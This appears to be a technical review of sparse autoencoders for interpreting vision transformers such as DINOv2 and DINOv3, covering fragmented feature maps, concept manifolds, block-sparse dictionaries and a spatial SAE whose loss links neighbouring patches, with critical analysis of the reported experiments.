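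In their later study of fragmented image features, Mencattini and colleagues name this tradeoff as one of two properties of the SAE objective that make fragmentation likely, because pieces of a concept may reconstruct better than the whole. The calculation makes this plausible for vision but doesn't measure it. Nobody knows which concepts DINOv2 represents or how often they occur together in a patch, and real concepts vary in strength and overlap.

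The theory also depends on what counts as a true concept. It penalises "dog head" for being a mixture, although most people would find that feature easy to understand. If the network has its own direction for dog heads, the same feature contributes 0 to P.

Substitutes for P don't resolve this. Mencattini and colleagues checked whether common interpretability scores improve, as P should, when an SAE is allowed more active features or a larger error. For top-k SAEs on a Gemma model, the scores a language model gave to explanations of features moved in the wrong direction in 89% of the comparisons. These scores may be bad measures of mixing. Another possible explanation is that the theorem concerns the best possible SAE for each budget, and the SAEs compared may not have been close to that.

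### Concepts that don't fit on one line

So far, we have treated each concept as a single direction that is either present or absent, but many visual properties vary continuously. For example, the edge of a round plate seen from above faces every direction as you follow it around the rim. Suppose the network represents an edge facing angle θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ), so that the points for all possible edges form a circle.

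No single feature can cover the circle, so an SAE with one active feature per patch has to cover it in pieces. Eight evenly spaced features leave an average error of about 5%, and 16 leave about 1.3%, so a larger dictionary reduces the error by cutting the circle more finely. On the image, the rim splits into 8 or 16 arcs, each with its own feature. With two active features per patch, four features (right, left, up and down) reconstruct every point exactly, and each fires on half of the rim.

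*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) calls such a curved set of activations a concept manifold and distinguishes three ways an SAE can represent one. In "capture", a small fixed group of features reconstructs the whole set. In "shattering", different features cover separate stretches, like the arcs of the rim. In "dilution", many overlapping features fire together, and no small group can reconstruct the whole set.

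Top-k SAEs trained on artificial data made from 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and spirals, captured the manifolds best with about four active features. They shattered the manifolds when fewer features were active and diluted them when more were. In the same study, SAEs trained on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, mostly diluted concepts such as colours and days of the week. Reconstructing a concept took far more features than it had dimensions. When the concept was the year, some features responded to a particular last digit and others to a decade.

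This complicates the use of random seeds to identify artifacts. Bhalla and colleagues point out that several sets of features can cover the same manifold equally well, so a new seed may place the boundaries elsewhere. The exact boundary between two arcs of the rim would then be an artifact of training, even though the network does represent the change in orientation along the rim.

### Selecting groups of directions

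If a concept occupies several dimensions, a dictionary could assign it several directions at once. *Structuring Sparsity* does this with block-sparse featurizers. They divide the dictionary into blocks of b directions and reconstruct a token as

x ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G D_G

where D_g contains the directions of block g and z_g is a list of b coefficients, which may be negative. For each token, the method keeps the k blocks with the largest norm ‖z_g‖ and sets the others to zero. With b = 1, this is a top-k SAE whose features can also take negative values.

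A block with two directions can cover the whole rim of the plate. Its coefficients are cos θ and sin θ, so its norm is √(cos²θ + sin²θ) = 1 all the way round. The norm shows where the rim is, and the coefficients show which way it faces. The budget limits only the number of blocks, so the second direction uses no more of it. An ordinary SAE uses another place in its budget for every dimension, so a small budget favours covering a manifold in pieces.

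Fel and colleagues tested three versions of the method, which differ in how they select blocks and in whether the directions within a block have to be perpendicular. The test data came from 128 artificial factors, half of them single directions and half curved manifolds. Each data point was the sum of four factors, without noise. The researchers matched every factor to one block and measured how much of that factor's contribution the block reconstructed:

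| Method | R² per factor |
|---|---|
| Block-sparse featurizers | 0.93–0.97 |
| Top-k SAE | about 0.53 |
| Ceiling, given the true subspaces | 0.99 |

The test let the SAE use as many features as the factor had dimensions, so its low score isn't simply the result of being limited to one direction. The SAE had spread the curved factors over more features than the test allowed. But the researchers generated the data from the same model that the block method assumes, so the experiment shows that an ordinary SAE breaks up concepts of this kind, but doesn't show whether DINOv3's concepts are of this kind.

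To test this, they calculated how many bits it takes to describe a DINOv3 token to a fixed accuracy, including the bits that specify which features are active. Blocks need far fewer bits for that specification. Choosing 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits, whereas choosing 64 active features out of 32,768 takes about 664. With four directions per block, both codes use 64 coefficients. The shortest descriptions had two to four directions per block, and blocks with room for 16 directions still used only about three on average.

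However, short descriptions are weak evidence that a feature matches a concept. SAEs learn the merged "dog head" feature because it also shortens the description of a head patch. Two concepts that usually occur together could share a block for the same reason.

### Older evidence from curve detectors

InceptionV1, a convolutional network that predates vision transformers, has a well-known group of neurons that detect curves. Each neuron responds to a narrow range of orientations, as do SAE features trained on the same layer. A single block from Fel and colleagues responds to all orientations. As the curve turns through a full circle, the block's output traces a closed loop, and its three main periodic components account for 89% of the variance. Control inputs with noise didn't produce the second and third components, so these come from the network.

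Fel and colleagues call the large number of SAE features for curves "an artifact of the featurizer". The block does show that these features share a geometry. But different neurons in the network already responded to different orientations before anyone trained a dictionary. The SAE made this division finer and filled gaps between the neurons.

### Smoother maps on DINOv3

The most direct evidence about fragmentation comes from maps of DINOv3's final layer. For each image, Fel and colleagues mapped the eight strongest features or blocks, scaled the maps to the same overall strength, and computed each map's roughness. Blocks gave smoother maps than single features at every sparsity level. With 64 active units per patch, maps from blocks of four directions were about five times smoother.

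Scaling removes the advantage faint maps would otherwise have, but it makes roughness depend strongly on region size. After scaling, a solid square of s by s patches away from the image border has a roughness of 4/s, so a 2 by 2 square scores 2 and an 8 by 8 square scores 0.5, although neither has any holes. Removing one patch from the middle of the larger square raises its roughness only to 0.57. The fivefold difference may therefore mostly reflect larger regions, which blocks could produce either by reuniting the pieces of a concept or by combining unrelated content.

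The two codes also differ in capacity. Sixty-four blocks of four directions use 256 coefficients per patch, and the SAE in the comparison uses 64. The experiment didn't include an SAE with 256 active features, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the grouping.

A second test measured how well the best single unit recognised each ImageNet class. Blocks had higher F1 scores than SAE features at every sparsity level. This F1 is calculated over whole images, unlike the patch-level F1 used for maps. Each image takes the score of its highest-scoring patch, so a unit that fires on one patch of a horse can do as well as one that covers the animal. The test also fitted a direction within each block to the class labels, which isn't possible with a single feature.

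Lighting is a better check because the correct answer is known. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve computer models of objects while moving an artificial sun around them. The strength of one block followed the amount of light on the object, for every object and at every height of the sun. They expect an SAE to divide lighting into many features by region and brightness, but they don't show an SAE's response to the same scenes.

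### Ears and faces as real parts

It makes sense for a network to distinguish a rabbit's ears from its face, so two features may be a correct description at a finer scale. The block-sparse method also separates them, with one block for ears and another for faces. Within the face block, the nose and the eyes occupy different regions. In the rabbit example, Fel and colleagues object that a single direction leaves out this variation within each part, but they don't present a single map of the whole rabbit as the goal.

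The ear feature would still score poorly on the usual metrics. If the rabbit covers 40 patches and the ears cover 8 of them, a perfect ear feature has an F1 of 0.33 for the label "rabbit". With a label for ears, it would score 1. A low F1 for an object class may therefore just mean that the labels are broader than the features. Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words with a capital L and a lowercase l, and they likewise consider such a split "not necessarily problematic", since both features are easy to identify.

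This defence covers splitting but not absorption. Features for ears and faces can coexist with one for the whole rabbit, and a dictionary with all three gives a complete description. Beattie and colleagues, using a large sparsity budget, found whole-object features for people and toilets in DINOv3. In absorption, the "rabbit" feature exists but doesn't activate on the face. Someone who reads its map would conclude that the network doesn't represent the face as part of a rabbit, which may be false.

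A linear probe could help distinguish the cases. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to recognise rabbits from patches of their bodies and ears only. If it also works on their faces, the network has a direction for "rabbit" that patches of different parts share, and a dictionary without a feature for that direction is incomplete. Removing the direction from all the patches would then show whether later layers use it to recognise the animal. If the probe fails on faces, the network may represent only the parts at that layer, and the split would accurately reflect what the network represents.

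Splitting into parts also can't explain every broken map. Mencattini and colleagues show incomplete features for grass and for a ceiling, neither of which has distinct parts like ears. Gradual changes in lighting could divide a ceiling into a few broad bands, as orientation divides the rim of a plate, but they wouldn't explain why features alternate between neighbouring patches that look the same.

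## The training objective ignores where patches lie

Mencattini and colleagues attribute breaks like those in the ceiling's map partly to the SAE's loss, which adds up a separate term for each patch and does not compare neighbouring patches. A feature that covers a region in one piece therefore does not lower the loss by doing so. In *Priors in Time* (2025), Lubana, Rager and colleagues had already made the same argument about successive words in a text.

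### The loss as a probability

The argument begins by reading the loss as a calculation of probabilities. Suppose that each token is a sum of dictionary vectors plus random noise:

xᵢ = Dzᵢ + noise

Here i numbers the patches, and the formula omits the offset b. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every dimension, a code that leaves a small error makes the token more probable than a code that leaves a large one:

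p(xᵢ | zᵢ) ∝ exp(−‖xᵢ − Dzᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

The calculation also needs a prior, meaning the probability of each code before anyone looks at the token. A prior that favours sparse codes falls as the activations grow, at a rate a:

p(zᵢ) ∝ exp(−a‖zᵢ‖₁)

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given the token is proportional to the product of these two expressions. The most probable code minimises the negative logarithm of that product. Multiplying by 2σ² gives

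‖xᵢ − Dzᵢ‖² + 2σ²a‖zᵢ‖₁

which is the ordinary SAE loss with λ = 2σ²a. Someone who trains an SAE with this loss is therefore looking for the codes that would be most probable if the prior were true. The SAE only approximates them, because its encoder produces each code in one step instead of searching for the best one.

### A separate prior for every patch

For a whole image, the loss adds up the penalties of all 256 patches. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the prior for the image is

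p(z₁, …, z₂₅₆) ∝ exp(−a‖z₁‖₁) × … × exp(−a‖z₂₅₆‖₁)

Probabilities multiply in this way when events are independent, so under this prior, a patch surrounded by grass is no more likely to show grass than a patch surrounded by sea.

For example, the strips 1,1,0,0 and 1,0,1,0 each have two patches with an activation of 1, so the prior gives both the same weight, e^(−2a). The weight doesn't depend on roughness, which is 1 for the first strip and 3 for the second.

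Lubana and colleagues show that other common SAEs imply independence too. For a top-k SAE, the implied prior is that each patch has k features drawn at random, independently of other patches. In their main experiments, Mencattini and colleagues allow 16 of 3,072 features per patch. Under the prior, two neighbouring patches would share 16 × 16 / 3,072 ≈ 0.08 features on average, so most neighbours would have none in common. In the variant where a whole batch shares one budget of active features, patches affect each other only through the total count, so adjacent patches are treated no differently from patches in separate photographs.

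The prior also assumes that every patch needs about the same number of features. A top-k SAE uses as many features for a patch of clear sky as for the crowded patch where a strap crosses the horse's flank. In sky patches, the extra features may encode tiny variations and can differ from patch to patch.

### Shuffling the patches

Mencattini and colleagues express the missing spatial information as a symmetry. Let X be the list of an image's tokens, Z the list of their codes and P any reordering of the patches. Then

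loss(PZ, PX) = loss(Z, X)

The proof is short because reordering the patches only changes the order in which the objective sums their losses. The plain SAEs in this study trained on shuffled tokens anyway, as did those by Stevens and colleagues.

The result requires the tokens and codes to move together. Suppose a strip shows two patches of grass and two of road, and that the token is a vector g of length 1 on grass and zero on road. With a grass feature that points along g, three cases are possible:

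| Tokens | Map of the grass feature | Squared error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| g, g, 0, 0 | 1,1,0,0 | 0 | 2λ |
| g, 0, g, 0 | 1,0,1,0 | 0 | 2λ |
| g, g, 0, 0 | 1,0,1,0 | 2 | 2λ |

Shuffling the tokens and the map in the same way leaves the loss unchanged. Shuffling only the map adds an error of 2, because the feature now misses a patch of grass and fires on a patch of road. The loss therefore doesn't reward maps whose active patches sit together, but it does penalise a map that doesn't match the image.

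The encoder also limits fragmentation. It computes each code from a single token, so identical tokens get identical codes wherever they lie. A feature can therefore have a hole in a ceiling only if the ceiling's tokens differ at least slightly.

### How closely neighbouring patches are related

Tokens within an image are not independent. Using DINOv2, Mencattini and colleagues found that a patch's neighbours explained more of its token than an equal number of patches chosen at random from the same image. Nearby patches were also more similar than distant ones at every layer.

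It matters that the random patches come from the same image, because all patches of an image share some information. Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *What matters for Representation Alignment*, found that the average of an image's patch tokens contains a lot of information about what the image shows. When they added half of the class token to every DINOv2 patch token, a readout's ImageNet accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, but patches of an object became more similar to unrelated background. If the random patches had come from other images, neighbouring patches would have seemed related just because they share this information.

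Singh and colleagues also measured spatial structure in 27 image networks. Their score is the average cosine similarity of patches less than half the grid's height apart, minus the average for patches farther apart. They then trained image generators to match each network's tokens. The score predicted the quality of the generated images much better than ImageNet accuracy did, with absolute correlations of 0.85 and 0.26. Spatial structure thus varies between networks, and at least one practical application benefits from it.

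Much of this relation exists before training, however. Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, calculated the rank correlation between how close two patches are and how similar their tokens are. In small networks with random weights and no position codes, it was about 0.57 to 0.64, because adjacent parts of a photograph usually look alike. After training, networks without position codes still had a clear correlation, but it fell to nearly zero when Mannes shuffled the patches before the first layer. Networks trained with position codes kept part of the correlation after shuffling.

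Image content and position codes can both make neighbours similar. The comparison in DINOv2 doesn't separate these causes, because true neighbours usually have more similar position codes than randomly chosen patches do. Subtracting the average token at each position first would remove most of the extra similarity that comes from position codes. The independence prior is wrong whatever the source of the similarity.

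### When a wrong prior does damage

A false prior can be harmless if the data are clear, so ignoring a patch's neighbours does harm mainly where its token is ambiguous. Suppose grass covers 1% of patches, and a token is 10,000 times more likely if its patch shows grass than if it doesn't. The probability of grass is then 99%. If grass in the neighbouring patches raises the prior from 1% to 90%, that probability rises only to 99.999%. But if the token is just 50 times more likely with grass, the same change in the prior raises the probability from 34% to 99.8%.

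Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that tokens already contain context, so a token may be less ambiguous than a single image patch. Their measurements show that neighbours help predict a token, but not that they help identify a concept once the token itself is known. Comparing a grass probe that uses only the patch's own token with one that also uses its neighbours' tokens would test this.

An ordinary SAE can learn dependent codes for related patches even though its prior treats patches as independent. In the plain SAE that Liao and colleagues trained on Qwen2.5-VL, each patch activated 256 of 114,688 features. Two patches of the same region shared about a third of their active features, or about 85, whereas the independence prior predicts 0.6. Features that fire almost everywhere account for some of this overlap, but the codes of related patches are clearly not independent.

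Lubana and colleagues give evidence that the prior matters in language models. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the 500 preceding tokens explained up to 80% of a token's variance. They built an alternative to the SAE that first predicts each token from its context and then applies a sparse code to the rest. On short stories it explained 73% of the variance, about the same as top-k SAEs (71–72%). The predicted part of its code was more similar to the slowly changing part of the model's activations, scoring 0.75 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for ordinary SAEs.

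This comparison shows that two codes can reconstruct about equally well and still differ greatly in how they change along a text. It doesn't isolate the effect of the prior, because the new method also receives the context as input and its predicted part has no sparsity constraint.

### Smooth maps without a spatial term

An objective can ignore where patches lie without fragmenting the feature maps. Principal component analysis also minimises a sum of squared errors over patches, and shuffling the patches doesn't change its result. Yet in the pictures by Fel and colleagues, its components vary smoothly over the rabbit. Each component's value is a weighted sum of the entries in a token's vector, so similar tokens get similar values.

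Linear probes, like SAEs, process one token at a time, and they identify many ADE20K classes well. Mencattini and colleagues compared the best SAE feature for each class with a probe, using only classes for which the probe's F1 exceeded 0.6. For plain top-k SAEs, the best feature reached on average 57.5% of the probe's F1. Single tokens therefore contain enough information for much better maps than the SAE's features provide. But the probes learn from labels, which SAEs don't have during training. Information about which patches are adjacent could partly replace those labels.

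### What turns small differences into holes

Compared with these methods, an SAE has an additional step that selects which features are active. Suppose that four patches of a ceiling have one place left in their budget, and that two features with perpendicular vectors compete for it:

| Patch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of "ceiling" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score of "pale" | 1.02 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
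| Active feature | pale | ceiling | pale | ceiling |

The scores differ by at most 6% from patch to patch, but the "ceiling" map is 0,1,0,1. Omitting a feature adds the square of its score to the error, so the total error is 1.00 + 0.94 + 1.00 + 0.98 = 3.92. Using "ceiling" on all four patches would give 1.04 + 0.94 + 1.06 + 0.98 = 4.02. The fragmented map therefore has a slightly lower loss, but even a weak penalty on roughness, like the one in Mencattini and colleagues' spatial SAE, would give the uniform map the lower loss.

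Training could also merge the two features into one "pale ceiling" feature that covers all four patches. The alternation is more likely to persist if the dictionary needs separate features for the two, for instance because many ceilings are dark and many pale things aren't ceilings.

A ReLU SAE doesn't fix the number of active features, so each feature's activation changes gradually as the token changes. Small differences between tokens can still make holes in a binary map of where a feature is active, but only where its activation is already weak. A hole next to a strong activation requires a larger difference between tokens, or a feature that has learned not to fire there, as in absorption.

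Even so, ReLU SAEs show much the same excess of fine detail as top-k SAEs, which means the top-k rule can't be the only cause. Mencattini and colleagues separated the features' maps into patterns that vary slowly across the grid and patterns that change from patch to patch, and did the same for hand-drawn outlines of objects and regions. For all four types of SAE they tried, on two collections of photographs, the finest patterns' share of the maps was more than four times their share of the outlines. The outlines are an imperfect standard, though, because people draw solid regions, while a correct feature for edges or small parts should change from patch to patch.

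A tight budget can also force features to change between similar tokens, as it did along the rim of the plate. Lubana and colleagues prove that this happens around any point where tokens vary in more independent directions than the number of features the budget allows. The proof assumes a low error, but a plain SAE with a small budget could keep the same features and have a larger error.

If tight budgets were the main problem, larger ones should improve the match with objects. The plain SAEs show the opposite:

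| Active features per patch | Top-k: R² | Top-k: F1 relative to probe | ReLU: R² | ReLU: F1 relative to probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.1% | 58.0% | 40.8% | 51.5% |
| 16 | 70.4% | 57.5% | 53.7% | 50.5% |
| 64 | 83.3% | 52.6% | 74.4% | 44.4% |
| 256 | 91.2% | 48.0% | 85.4% | 27.8% |

This doesn't rule out budget-related holes. F1 also falls when a feature fires outside its object, which becomes more likely as more features are active. Each row also uses separately trained SAEs, so the features themselves may differ between rows.

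A more specific test would keep a trained top-k SAE fixed and raise k only when drawing the maps. If a hole in a feature's map closes, the feature had a positive score there but fell outside the original top k. If the hole remains even with no limit on k, the feature's score there is not positive, which suggests absorption or a real change in the token.

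## Linking neighbouring patches: the spatial sparse autoencoder

Raising k on a trained SAE shows which holes come from the budget but doesn't change the training objective. Mencattini and colleagues changed the objective by building a spatial sparse autoencoder (spatial SAE), whose loss compares the codes of neighbouring patches. DINOv2 stays frozen, so any change in the maps comes from the new encoder and its training.

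### A shared part and a local part

The method starts from a new assumption in place of the independence prior, which its inventors call the Markov-Field Linear Representation Hypothesis. (In a Markov field, each variable depends directly only on its neighbours.) A token is still a sparse sum of dictionary vectors, but the code of patch i now has two parts:

zᵢ = sᵢ + rᵢ

The smooth part s represents what a patch shares with its surroundings. The local part r, called the "innovation", represents what the surroundings don't predict. For example, if a thin pole stands in front of a wall, s should represent the wall and r the pole.

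For one image, the loss is

½ Σᵢ‖xᵢ − D(sᵢ + rᵢ)‖² + λ_S‖S‖₁ + λ_R‖R‖₁ + (μ/2) × [roughness(S) + κ‖R‖² − roughness(R)]

S and R collect the two parts for all patches, and μ sets the strength of the spatial terms. Top-k versions drop the two sparsity penalties because they fix the number of active features directly. The number κ is the greatest roughness a map can have if its squared values add up to one. The term κ‖R‖² keeps the local penalty from becoming negative. Without it, training could lower the loss without limit by strengthening a checkerboard pattern.

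On a strip of four patches, κ is 3.41 and the bracket gives these costs:

| Map of one feature | Cost in the smooth part | Cost in the local part |
|---|---|---|
| 1,1,1,1 | 0 | 13.7 |
| 1,0,1,1 | 2 | 8.2 |
| 1,1,0,0 | 1 | 5.8 |
| 1,0,1,0 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 0,1,0,0 | 2 | 1.4 |

Changing the 0 in 1,0,1,1 to a 1 lowers the smoothness penalty from 2 to 0. The penalties that Liao and colleagues used for Qwen2.5-VL can't encourage this, because they rise whenever a feature fires on an additional patch.

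The local penalty might break up thin objects, which the local part is meant to represent. On the full grid, each patch away from the border has 12 neighbours within two steps, and κ is about 16. A local feature that fires at strength 1 on an isolated patch therefore incurs a penalty of about 16 − 12 = 4. In the middle of a long vertical pole, four of a patch's 12 neighbours also show the pole, so the penalty for that patch is about 16 − 8 = 8, twice the penalty for an isolated patch. Mencattini and colleagues don't report separate scores for thin objects.

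### Encoding a patch from its neighbours

In the top-k version with 16 active features, the dictionary has 2,688 smooth features and 384 local ones. The encoder processes each patch as follows:

1. It collects the tokens of the 12 neighbours, with a learned vector standing in for any that would lie outside the image.
2. It projects the average of these tokens to form a query, and the individual tokens to form keys and values. The keys and values also include a learned code for each neighbour's relative position.
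3. It combines the neighbours by attention, adds the result to the query and keeps the 14 largest positive scores. These are the patch's smooth code.
4. It decodes the smooth code and subtracts the result from the patch's own token.
5. A second encoder reads the remainder and keeps the two strongest local features.
6. The two reconstructions add up to the final one.

The alternative to the SAE that Lubana and colleagues built for text follows a similar order.

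The patch's own token doesn't enter the computation until step 4, so 14 of the 16 features active on a patch depend only on its surroundings. If a small bird fills one patch of a clear sky, the sky feature will fire on the bird. Two adjacent patches also share six of their 12 neighbours, so their smooth codes would be somewhat alike even if all the tokens were unrelated.

### Synthetic images with known concepts

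Nobody knows DINOv2's true concepts, so the researchers first tested the method on artificial data. Each artificial image was a 16 by 16 grid of vectors built from 256 known directions. Every image contained nine smooth concepts and four local ones. The map of each smooth concept came from blurred random noise, while each local concept occupied alternate patches around a random centre.

The researchers varied the size and smoothness of these maps in 60 combinations. For each combination they trained a plain and a spatial SAE with five random seeds, which gave 300 matched pairs for each of four SAE types. Two of these are the top-k and ReLU SAEs. BatchTopK shares one budget across a batch, and JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the spatial version won:

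| Measure | Top-k | BatchTopK | ReLU | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with true directions | 100% | 100% | 85.7% | 98.7% |
| Less mixing of concepts | 100% | 100% | 87.7% | 96.0% |
| F1 for where concepts occur | 100% | 100% | 85.0% | 100% |
| R² | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

These win rates are weaker evidence for the spatial penalty than they seem, because in this experiment the spatial SAE received the smooth and local components of the data as separate inputs, whereas the plain SAE received only their sum. Even without the spatial penalty, an SAE with the separate inputs beat the plain top-k SAE on each recovery measure in 98–99% of 159 configurations.

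At the strength used for the table, the penalty improved on the version without one in 80–85% of configurations, depending on the measure. A weaker penalty helped in 91–96% of them and a stronger one in only 64–79%. The data suited the method because the local concepts occupied alternate patches, the kind of pattern the local penalty favours.

For three of the SAE types, the results fit the tradeoff that Mencattini and colleagues had described earlier, in which purer features reconstruct worse. JumpReLU improved on both purity and reconstruction. The researchers infer that a suitable SAE type can avoid the tradeoff, but they don't identify what makes JumpReLU suitable. The tradeoff limits only the best possible SAE at each budget, so JumpReLU could also have improved on both because its plain version had trained poorly on the mixed data. JumpReLU was no longer an exception on DINOv2, where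 nobody can supply the two components separately and the spatial version lowered its R² from 52.2% to 41.4%.

### More complete maps on DINOv2

The main experiment used ADE20K images and the final layer of the base DINOv2 with four registers. Each SAE had 3,072 features, with about 16 active per patch. The metric for individual features was normalised F1, which is the best feature's F1 as a percentage of a linear probe's, averaged over the classes that the probe identifies well. For example, if the probe reaches 0.80 for "grass" and the best feature reaches 0.52, the class contributes 65.

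Region coherence measures the whole code instead of one feature. For two patches at grid distance δ, it takes the cosine similarity of their codes, after subtracting the image's average code. Then

region coherence = 100 × average over δ of (similarity within a region − similarity between regions)

The comparison uses equal distances because patches of one region tend to lie close together, and nearby patches are alike anyway.

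| Top-k SAE, 16 active features | Plain | Spatial |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised F1 | 57.5 | 65.4 |
| Region coherence | 15.5 | 25.9 |
| R² | 70.4% | 52.4% |

The F1 gain is several times the variation between seeds, which was one to two points. For the other SAE types, F1 rose by 4.4 to 5.0 points and R² fell by 11 to 17. In the pictures, the plain SAE's features for ceilings, water and grass had holes or broke into separate pieces, while the spatial SAE's features covered larger unbroken areas. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers had picked photographs on which the plain SAE's features did well.

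They had chosen the encoder, the strength of the penalty and the split between smooth and local features partly by normalised F1 on ADE20K, which could inflate the result there. COCO-Stuff, a larger collection with 171 labelled classes, is a cleaner test because they retrained everything on it without new tuning. F1 rose by 1.4 to 7.1 points, depending on the SAE type, and region coherence rose by 6.5 to 9.0.

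A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also rated the best feature for each class from seven images, without being told which SAE had produced it. On COCO-Stuff, its ratings on a ten-point scale rose by 0.34 to 0.74 points for how well the maps covered their objects, and by 0.14 to 0.73 for whether a feature marked the same kind of thing in every image. Smoothing can make a map look better but has no obvious way to make a feature more consistent across images, so the small gain in consistency is more informative. However, it comes from only one training run per SAE.

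### How much coherence the method builds in

*Projecting Assumptions*, by Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), argues that every SAE design rests on an assumption about how a network encodes concepts, which limits what the SAE can detect. An SAE trained to give neighbouring patches similar codes will produce spatially coherent codes whether or not the network's concepts are spatially coherent.

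The same issue arises for text. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) trained some of an SAE's features to behave similarly on successive words. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes these features as "smooth by design, because its contrastive loss encourages them to be".

The effect of stronger penalties shows that region coherence can rise for the wrong reasons. Mencattini and colleagues increased μ in a version of the spatial SAE whose smooth encoder reads the patch's own token. The median changes were:

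| Change in μ | R² | Normalised F1 | Region coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.001 | −5.5 | +6.5 | +2.5 |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | −25.9 | +6.8 | +0.1 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | −27.9 | −43.1 | +16.0 |

The last step ruined the features, yet it raised coherence more than any other. Averaging codes over neighbouring patches can also raise the coherence score. Suppose each code is the sum of a signal of length 1, which is the same throughout its region, and unrelated noise of length 2. Two patches in the same region then have a similarity of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If each code is averaged over a separate set of four patches in the region, the squared noise falls from 4 to 1 and the similarity rises to 0.5, while patches in different regions stay dissimilar. Averaging does the most harm at region boundaries, where it mixes the regions, but the score excludes boundary patches.

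A measure used for the text SAEs avoids part of this problem by dividing each change in a feature by the change in the underlying token. This allows a feature to change sharply where the network's activity does. Nobody has published an equivalent measure for patches.

F1 is harder to raise artificially, because people drew the labels and the SAE never used them in training. Liao and colleagues, by contrast, scored S²AE against the same kind of computed regions that they had trained it on. But the labels are also biased, because ADE20K divides a scene into regions such as wall, sky and car, and the smooth part of the code favours features with that shape. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes that vision SAEs also find parts, textures and other attributes. A perfect feature for brick edges would score badly as a wall detector, and the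 benchmark has no class for which it would score well. F1 also ignores photographs in which a class is absent, so a grass feature that fires on a carpet is penalised only if the same photograph contains grass.

Even so, most of what the spatial SAE fills in is probably correct. The success of the linear probes implies that most patches of an object contain evidence of its class, so a hole in the plain SAE's map usually lies on such a patch. But the spatial SAE estimates the smooth code from neighbours alone, so its map doesn't show whether a filled patch contains the evidence or only its neighbours do. Running the probe on the filled patches would show how many contain it.

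Two simple controls would also help. The first is to smooth the plain SAE's finished maps before computing F1, for instance by giving each patch the majority value of its neighbours. If this also raised F1 by eight points, there would be little need for a new dictionary. The second is to train the spatial SAE with each patch linked to 12 random patches from the same photograph. Any gain that remained would come from image-wide content rather than the neighbourhood.

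### Smoothing without a local part

Mencattini and colleagues did run one important control. It applies the roughness penalty to the whole code, with no local part. At its best setting, this simpler SAE reached a normalised F1 of 66.0, slightly above the 65.4 of the full method:

| | μ | Normalised F1 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE | 0 | 57.5 | 70.4% |
| Full method | 0.001 | 65.4 | 52.4% |
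| Smoothing only, best run | 0.01 | 66.0 | 41.9% |
| Two-part code, best run | 0.01 | 71.0 | 35.1% |

The two middle rows aren't directly comparable. The control's penalty is ten times stronger, and its R² is another 10 points lower. The 66.0 comes from the best run, while the 65.4 is an average over five seeds. The full method estimates its smooth code from neighbouring patches, whereas the control and the two-part code in the last row use each patch's own token.

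A fairer comparison keeps the encoder and the penalty strength fixed. At μ = 0.001, the two-part code had a higher F1 than smoothing alone in all 14 matched pairs, by 6.1 points on average. Its R² was only 0.8 points lower. The same μ doesn't penalise the two SAEs exactly equally, because the loss divides each penalty by the number of features in its part of the dictionary. But this can't explain much of the difference in F1, since the two SAEs reconstructed almost equally well. The local part evidently helps, probably because the smooth features no longer have to account for edges and other small details.

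At μ = 0.01, the advantage shrank to 0.2 points, with a spread of 3.3, and the two-part code's R² was 7.3 points lower. The two-part code's best run still reached 71.0, but that was the best of 14, and the control apparently had only two runs at each strength because it has no budget to divide. If the 14 runs averaged around 66 with a spread of about 3, one would probably reach 71 even without a real advantage.

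Smoothing alone scored slightly higher on region coherence, by 2.9 points at μ = 0.001, so a roughness penalty is enough to produce coherent codes. But to match labelled objects better without losing much more variance, the SAE also needed some features that were free to vary.

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues found something similar in text. Their loss makes features more alike on adjacent words than on words from different passages. When they replaced it with a plain penalty on the difference between adjacent words, a small probe's accuracy at recognising the subject of a text fell by 7 percentage points. With the original loss, their SAE reconstructed Gemma 2's activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, explaining 75% of the variance compared with 76%. All of its features were still computed from the current word, and only a fifth of them had to be consistent between adjacent words.

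### The same reconstruction with fewer features

The spatial SAE's higher F1 comes with a much lower R², and plain SAEs also tend to get higher F1 when they reconstruct less. The sweep over budgets shows both trends for top-k SAEs:

| Active features per patch | Plain: R² | Plain: F1 | Spatial: R² | Spatial: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.1% | 58.0 | 45.1% | 67.0 |
| 16 | 70.4% | 57.5 | 52.4% | 65.4 |
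| 32 | 78.1% | 56.1 | 57.5% | 63.0 |
| 64 | 83.3% | 52.6 | 61.1% | 61.0 |
| 128 | 87.3% | 48.3 | 64.9% | 58.9 |
| 256 | 91.2% | 48.0 | 69.1% | 57.3 |

At every budget, the spatial SAE leads by 7 to 11 points. Comparing SAEs with the same R² instead gives a different result. With 256 active features, the spatial SAE has an R² of 69.1% and an F1 of 57.3. The plain SAE achieves practically the same with 16. Similar pairs exist for the other SAE types:

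| SAE type | R², plain and spatial | Active features, plain and spatial | F1, plain and spatial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 61.1%, 61.1% | 8, 64 | 58.0, 61.0 |
| BatchTopK | 57.9%, 58.8% | 8, 32 | 54.2, 56.6 |
| BatchTopK | 69.2%, 68.4% | 16, 128 | 55.9, 55.0 |
| JumpReLU | 67.5%, 67.4% | 32, 256 | 49.8, 52.2 |
| ReLU | 66.1%, 66.1% | 32, 128 | 49.1, 44.8 |

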